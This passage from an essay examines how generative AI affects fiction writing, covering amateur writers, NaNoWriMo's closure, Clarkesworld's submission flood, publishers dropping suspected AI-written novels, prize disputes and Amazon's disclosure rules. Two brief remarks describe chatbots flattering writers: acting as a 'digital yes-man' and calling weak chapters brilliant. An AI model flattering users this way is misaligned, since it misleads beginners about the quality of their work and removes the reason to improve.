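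Personal ties like these only partly protect amateurs from competition. The fan-fiction author whose impatient reader asked ChatGPT for the next instalment kept that reader but was still hurt. Comments, the main reward for posting a free story, can also lose value, because an author who has received several fake compliments may start to doubt the real ones. About 26% of the roughly 47,500 complaints that AO3's abuse team received in 2025 were about spam comments, though the site doesn't say whether AI wrote those comments.

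Jha wants readers as well. She says authors don't write for money or fame, but feel they have to share their stories in the hope of connecting with someone, and that the "high of publication" still drives her. Many amateurs, though, seem to make things without looking for an audience of strangers. Pelz and colleagues report that 52% of American adults made or performed art in 2022, while 21% shared their own art or performances online. The 52% includes everything from singing to woodwork, however, and people can also share a poem by reading it to a friend.

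Writers could read one another's books. Suppose 1,000 amateurs each write a novel a year and would like 20 people to read it. If each of them reads 20 of the others' novels a year, every novel can have its 20 readers. At eight hours a book, that takes each writer about three hours a week. This is a lot of reading by American standards, but keen readers already do more.

Such a group could keep going however many novels machines produced. It would also resemble the future Majmudar described, in which novelists write for other novelists. A public literary culture needs strangers who read the same books and argue about them, and the pleasure of writing doesn't guarantee them. *Apocalypse Now and Then* (Roy, 2026) describes how suspicion is already damaging that culture, with publishers treating new writers' work like a possible crime scene.

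Enjoying writing doesn't protect anyone's income. Hobbyists have no royalties to lose, but published novelists who lose paid work to AI may have less time to write, even if they enjoy it as much as ever.

### Why National Novel Writing Month closed

The nonprofit behind National Novel Writing Month, or NaNoWriMo, announced in 2025 that it was closing (Publishers Weekly, 2025), and AI looks at first like the cause. Chris Baty started the event in 1999 with 21 writers. Participants tried to write 50,000 words in 30 days, and volunteers ran online forums and local gatherings to encourage them. More than 400,000 people took part in the nonprofit's programmes in 2022, according to *The NaNoWriMo organization is shutting down*.

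NaNoWriMo attributed its closure mainly to money. In its closing email, it said it had struggled financially for six years, so its troubles began well before ChatGPT. According to Reactor, its board received complaints in 2023 that staff had mishandled an accusation of child endangerment against a volunteer, and the organisation shut its forums.

In 2024, NaNoWriMo said it neither supported nor condemned any approach to writing, but added that condemning AI outright "has classist and ableist undertones", as quoted by Slashdot. One of its reasons was that some writers can't afford to hire people to help them. The bestselling authors Maureen Johnson and Daniel José Older resigned from its board in response. TechCrunch reports that NaNoWriMo denied that the disputes over AI and moderation had directly led to its closure, though losing supporters probably hurt its finances.

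The closure is therefore poor evidence that people have lost interest in writing novels. The farewell email described the community's size as still impressive. Participants lost an organisation that helped strangers write together in 2025, but anyone can still write 50,000 words in November without one. The quarrel even supports the idea that amateurs value writing itself. A model can produce a draft of that length in under an hour, so the challenge makes sense only to people who want to do the writing.

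### Will beginners still learn?

AI may discourage beginners but not people who already love writing. A child's first story is usually bad, and the child can now compare it with a chatbot's version within seconds. Some will give up before they get good enough to enjoy writing. The children's author Emily Gale worries about this mainly because AI is "quite good" and much easier than doing the work yourself. Gale thinks the struggle leads to the euphoria at the end, and that people who see the struggle only as suffering will be tempted to skip it.

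Chiang makes a similar point about schoolwork, comparing a student who uses ChatGPT to someone who uses a forklift in the weight room and gets no stronger. An MIT experiment described in Truthdig gives this some support. People who wrote exam-style essays with ChatGPT used a narrower range of brain networks and struggled to quote what they had just written. But they were answering set questions, not writing stories they cared about, and the result doesn't show that anyone wanted to write less afterwards.

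AI might also help some people start writing. A memoirist writing in Fortune (2026) used it as a copy editor, brainstorming partner and test reader, and says it made writing more accessible without reducing the talent required. But the memoirist also warns that a chatbot is a "digital yes-man" that praises people until they stop thinking. When magazines rejected Jha's teenage poems and stories, she studied craft books and tried again, and she is now grateful for the rejections. A beginner who hears only praise has less reason to study and try again.

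The share of American adults who took a creative writing class roughly doubled between 2002 and 2012, then stayed near 2% through 2022. The next survey, expected in 2027, will be the first to show whether fewer adults take these classes now that AI can write for them.

### The comparison with chess

Chess is the most common example of a pastime that survived defeat by machines. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and the strongest programs have long been able to beat any human. Chiang notes that one of them, AlphaZero, played 44 million games during its training, far more than a person could play in a lifetime. Many people still play chess, and they don't consider a game with a friend pointless just because a phone could beat them both.

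Most chess players were never going to be world champion, so it made little difference to them when computers became the best players. Amateur novelists are in the same position. Millions of people have written novels even though they could have borrowed Tolstoy from a library instead.

The comparison with chess fails for readers. Two people who play chess both want a game, and each provides one for the other. A novelist wants to be read, but a reader wants a good book and can get one elsewhere. A chess player can also choose to play a computer, but someone who wants a human opponent needs to find only one other person who wants the same, while a novelist who hopes to make a living needs thousands of readers.

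Chess organisers can also keep machines out of competitions by banning computer help and watching the players during a game, but nobody can watch a novelist work for two years. Chess programs give learners more reliable feedback than chatbots give writers. A program shows a player that a move lost the game. A novel has no final score, so a chatbot can call a weak chapter brilliant and the writer may believe it.

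Professional chess survives, even though computers play better, because spectators want to see which person wins. Some readers likewise want novels to be written by people, but the experiments with AI labels suggest that this preference is usually weak.

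## How magazines, publishers and prizes have responded

Editors, publishers and prize juries can't watch authors write, so they have to judge whether a manuscript is machine-written by reading it or by checking whatever records the author kept. Since 2023, several of them have had to do this in public. Their disputes show how screening can fail and what people do to fix it, but not how often it fails. This is because journalists rarely report that an editor correctly rejected a machine-written story, and they can't report on a machine-written book that nobody suspects.

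### A magazine with too many stories

*Clarkesworld*, an American online magazine of science fiction and fantasy, took submissions all year and paid 12 cents a word. Before October 2022, its editor, Neil Clarke, banned fewer than 25 people a month for sending plagiarised or machine-written stories. Fast Company Middle East reports that monthly bans rose to 50 in December, just after ChatGPT's release, and to nearly 120 in January. Clarke closed submissions on 20 February 2023. By noon that day, the magazine had received 700 genuine and 500 machine-written stories since the start of the month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

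Human writers were submitting about as many stories as usual. They had sent Clarkesworld 700 by noon on February 20, a rate of about 1,000 for the month, and Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* puts the usual volume at 1,100 a month. The machine-written stories added about 70% to the number the editors had to read.

Clarke thought AI detectors were too unreliable to use. He could recognise machine-written stories from traits in the writing, the files and the way people submitted them, but the time this took was a problem. In a post that Willison (2023) quotes, he also noted that well-known magazines that were always open to submissions received many more of these stories than magazines that opened for short periods or paid less. Websites that promote writing as a way to make money tended to send people to the magazines that were always open. A magazine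 can therefore protect itself by opening for only a few weeks a year, but this also gives genuine writers fewer chances to submit.

Clarke rejected a submission fee because it would sacrifice too many genuine authors, and ruled out printed submissions as unworkable for the magazine. Suppose a magazine charges $3 a story and accepts one in 200 genuine submissions. Writers then pay a total of $600 in fees for every story it buys, as much as the author of a 5,000-word story would earn. The fee would deter people who send machine-written stories in bulk, since they sell hardly any of them. It would also deter beginners, who don't sell many either, and writers in places like Lagos, where $3 is a larger sum than in New York.

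*Clarkesworld* reopened within weeks, in March 2023, with extra checks on new submissions and no fee. At its usual volume, though, each week of closure shut out about 250 genuine stories.

### Publishers and agents drop books

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* before Hachette released it in Britain in November 2025. Hachette's American imprint Orbit planned an edition for April 2026. Readers had been complaining about the prose for months when *The New York Times* approached Hachette with evidence of AI use, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). Hachette then cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold 1,800 printed copies, as The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use* reports. Ballard denied writing the book with AI and said an acquaintance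 she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it.

Hachette never said definitively how the book was written, and Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, finds no consensus. The publisher made a mistake either way, because either its editors failed to notice, as ordinary readers did, that a model wrote much of the novel, or it withdrew a novel that Ballard wrote.

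A much larger deal collapsed that summer. Jerry Falade, a Nigerian chemistry PhD student in Dallas, had sold his first crime novel and a second book to Minotaur, part of Macmillan, for a reported $2.4 million after 14 bidders competed. On 29 July 2026 his agents withdrew the manuscript. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), one of the agents, Marc Gerald, said they had asked Falade about AI use while submitting the book to publishers and could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed. Falade replied that the story, characters, humour and voice were all his, and that he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages from when he was writing.

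Fourteen bids suggest that editors liked the book, so its quality wasn't the issue. SmarterArticles describes a commercial risk. American copyright law doesn't protect text that a machine generated without enough human authorship, so a publisher could pay $2.4 million for a novel and then be unable to stop others from copying it. That risk can be a reason to drop a book even if nobody has shown that a model wrote it.

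In November 2026 Kathryn O'Connor Mertens was also accused of using AI to write her novel, *Wild Horse Country*. She denies it and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research will prove she didn't, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. In *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, the literary scout Kelly Farber says the industry is having "witch hunts" and wants agents to act together. With a shared rule, authors would at least know which records to keep before anyone accuses them.

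### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation's annual prize for unpublished stories received 7,806 entries in 2026. Judges cut them to a shortlist of 25 and chose regional winners, who get £2,500 each, according to Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a 61-year-old from Trinidad and Tobago. The British magazine *Granta* published the story online on 12 May.

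Critics, academics and social media users soon said that the story read like AI. Dancey-Downs's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* quotes one of the lines that puzzled people: "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men". An odd line is poor evidence of AI, because people write them too. The foundation had not used AI detectors. According to ThePrint's *Did an AI-written story win the Commonwealth Prize?*, it said that without a reliable detector the prize "must operate on the principle of trust".

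*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), pointed out that the magazine's editors had no say in choosing the winners. *Granta* had also shown the story to the chatbot Claude. Its answer was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though a few passages, including one about farming, didn't fit the pattern. This is some evidence, since Desai and colleagues found that the best chatbots are now good at recognising AI prose. But one answer can't settle who wrote the story, and "not unaided" could mean anything from a wholly generated story to a few corrected sentences.

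Nazir insisted that the story was his own. Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the regional prize in 2015, was furious that the foundation stood by Nazir, and he told people to judge with their own eyes, according to Global Voices' *The Serpent in the Code* (2026). The foundation instead examined writers' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*. It said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI and awarded him the overall prize of £5,000.

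Reviewing writers' papers is more practical for a small shortlist than for every entry. If checking one writer's papers takes two hours, a shortlist of 25 takes 50 hours, while 7,806 entries would take one person nearly eight years of full-time work. Running a detector on every entry would be quick, but even if people had written them all, a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 78. Checking only the shortlist avoids both problems, but by then a machine-written entry may already have taken a place from a human one.

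*Granta* decided not to enter any more publishing partnerships that give it no editorial control. That protects the magazine, but future winners may lose a prominent place to publish, even though the foundation cleared the author whose story caused the dispute.

### A French bestseller under suspicion

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born writer who lives in Quebec, published his first novel with the Montreal firm Boréal. *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying") follows a Haitian refugee on his journey to Quebec. It became Boréal's greatest success since the firm was founded in 1963, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien nominated for the 2026 Goncourt Prize* (2026). Grasset released it in France on 19 August 2026, and two weeks later it was one of 16 books nominated for the Prix Goncourt, the country's most prestigious literary award.

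On 21 September the novel also won the Prix du Roman Fnac. The same day, an X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly, "Expose your Claude") cited the detector Pangram in alleging that excerpts of it were almost entirely written by AI. Four days later Boréal suspended Orélien's promotional tour, saying it was concerned for his well-being. *La Presse* had also revealed that a column he published in 2013 was nearly all a lightly altered translation of an article from a Philippine newspaper, according to 24matins' *Thélyson Orélien nie l’IA dans son roman, mais admet des plagiats* (2026). This damaged Orélien's credibility, but it isn't evidence that AI wrote the novel, because the column predates AI chatbots that could write such text.

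Orélien replied in detail on 13 October. He said he had begun the novel in 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019. He said he had used AI for research, for instance on foreign idioms, but that no sentence in the book came from AI. He apologised for plagiarism in his early work and condemned the threats and racist harassment he had received. By then the novel was no longer being considered for the Goncourt.

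Boréal at first stood by him. It said it could not verify anything that happened before it received the manuscript in September 2025, and that demanding proof from authors was not its role. Orélien had been compiling a record of how he wrote the book, with Boréal's support, but he gave this up, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (2026). He said he had nothing to prove to his accusers.

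On 21 October Boréal changed its position. It had ordered an outside analysis of different versions of the manuscript, which found "AI markers" in the metadata, the information a computer stores about a file. Boréal said it would not reprint the novel or publish any more of his books. It also said it didn't know how much AI he had used and would probably never find out, according to The Canadian Press' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026).

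Traces in a file are better evidence than a detector's score, which depends only on style. They are still hard to interpret here, because some might come from the research for which Orélien had already said he used AI. A file reliably dated to 2019 would have been strong evidence for him, since ChatGPT was released in 2022, but it would not have ruled out a later revision with AI. He may have lost his old files, so his decision to stop collecting evidence doesn't prove that he used AI to write the book.

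The novel sold nearly 65,000 copies in France in its first six weeks, and sales peaked after the accusation, according to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (2026). The Fnac prize came on the same day as the accusation, so it is unclear which caused the peak. Boréal later reported slower sales in Quebec, while the bookshop chain Renaud-Bray noticed no significant change. By 14 October, readers had made 1,713 reservations for the e-book through Quebec's national library. Some of them may have wanted to judge the prose for themselves.

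### Coral Hart and Amazon's rules

Self-publishing authors can avoid all these filters. Coral Hart's 200 novels in a year sold about 50,000 copies, and she told *The New York Times* that the books had earned a six-figure sum, according to Futurism. If the total was only $100,000, that is $500 a novel and about $2 a copy. An editor's rejection would set her back very little time, because she could have another draft in under an hour.

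Readers don't seem to like the books much. The romance novelist Ella Dawson noticed that most of Hart's books on Goodreads have one or two stars, according to Aftermath, which argues that the business works only for someone who doesn't care whether the books are good. Goodreads users may be harsher than other buyers, and some may have rated the books after learning that Hart used AI. Even if readers dislike the books, Hart can use 21 pen names to make money from many people who each buy only one.

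Since September 2023 Amazon has limited authors to three new titles a day on Kindle Direct Publishing, and it requires them to tell Amazon if a book contains AI-generated text. Three titles a day is 1,095 a year, more than five times as many as Hart published. The limit may stop people who upload books automatically by the thousand, but it hardly affects anyone who spends even an hour on each. The number of new e-books on Amazon rose by about 75% between 2023 and 2025 with the limit in place. It might have risen further without the limit, but only Amazon has the records needed to check.

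The disclosure rule does little for readers because Amazon does not publish authors' answers. Hart conceals her use of AI, while Elizabeth Ann West, who co-founded a company that publishes only AI-generated novels, puts a notice on each book's Amazon page. "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," West says in The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*. An honest publisher like West's loses sales by including a notice that its competitors can leave out. Publishing every author's answer would give shoppers more information, but it would also make lying more profitable unless Amazon checked the answers.

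Authors sometimes reveal their use of AI by accident. Readers of the romance novel *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* found a chatbot's note in the third chapter about having rewritten the passage to sound more like another novelist, J. Bree. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* reproduces the note. It is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, because a novelist would have no reason to put such a note in a love scene. But it shows only that a model rewrote one passage, not how much of the book came from AI.

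### A logo for people and a prize for machines

In March 2026 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, launched a "Human Authored" logo that authors can use to declare that a machine did not write their book. The logo is informative only if dishonest authors find it harder or riskier to use than honest ones do. A well-known novelist who lied would risk a career, while someone with 21 pen names would risk only one of them. The logo would therefore be most believable on books by established authors, even though they need it least.

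Nobody seems to have published evidence that such logos work. Correct labels helped the human passages in Haverals and Martin's experiment, but shoppers have more reason than the participants did to suspect that a label is false. The Society could run a detector on a random sample of books with the logo, ask the writers of flagged books for their drafts, and publish the number of false declarations it found. An online bookshop could show the logo to half its customers and compare sales.

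In mid-October 2026 the Society also helped to launch a charter under which agents, publishers and prizes would promise to use generative AI only in a "transparent, responsible and ethical way". It withdrew about a week later, after a backlash from its members. Dancey-Downs thinks the word "ethical" sounds insincere when AI companies train their models on stolen books.

At about the same time, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, a French prize for fiction written by a language model, opened for entries. The winner will get help with publishing the work. Entrants have to submit their prompts and explain their process to document that a machine wrote the text, the opposite of what Falade and Nazir had to document. The jury could still have trouble detecting whether an entrant has improved the model's prose by hand.

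Dancey-Downs calls the prize "a dispiriting provocation" at a time when writers are organising against machine-made novels. The prize at least involves no deception, and if more AI novels were as open about their origins, fewer human authors would be suspected of using AI. Her complaint about training is harder to answer, because a model's output depends on other people's books even when its user is open about using AI. The prize also seems unlikely to dissuade many people from passing off AI text as their own, since Hart made six figures doing so.

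### What screening costs new writers

Falade, Ballard and Orélien all came under suspicion over books that would have launched or greatly advanced their careers. This fits Akerlof's argument, which implies that unknown authors suffer first. A few cases can't confirm it, because an accusation against a newcomer with a $2.4 million deal or a place on the Goncourt list makes a better news story than one against a writer with modest sales.

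Still, new writers are at a disadvantage when they have to prove that their work is their own. A novelist who published several books before November 2022 can use them to show a style that no chatbot produced, while a beginner has only drafts and notes. If someone writes by hand and types up the final version, the computer file may look just like one with a chatbot's text pasted in. Drafts will also become less convincing as people learn to generate them, though dated messages to friends are harder to invent after an accusation.

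Refusing unsolicited manuscripts harms new writers even more. Suppose a small publisher reads 1,000 unsolicited manuscripts a year and finds five first novels it wants to publish. If people send another 2,000 machine-written manuscripts, the publisher has to triple its reading time, skim, or accept submissions only from agents. The last option solves the problem immediately, and the publisher can still publish five good books by writers who have agents. Readers wouldn't notice the loss of the five first novels, because they would never have heard of them.
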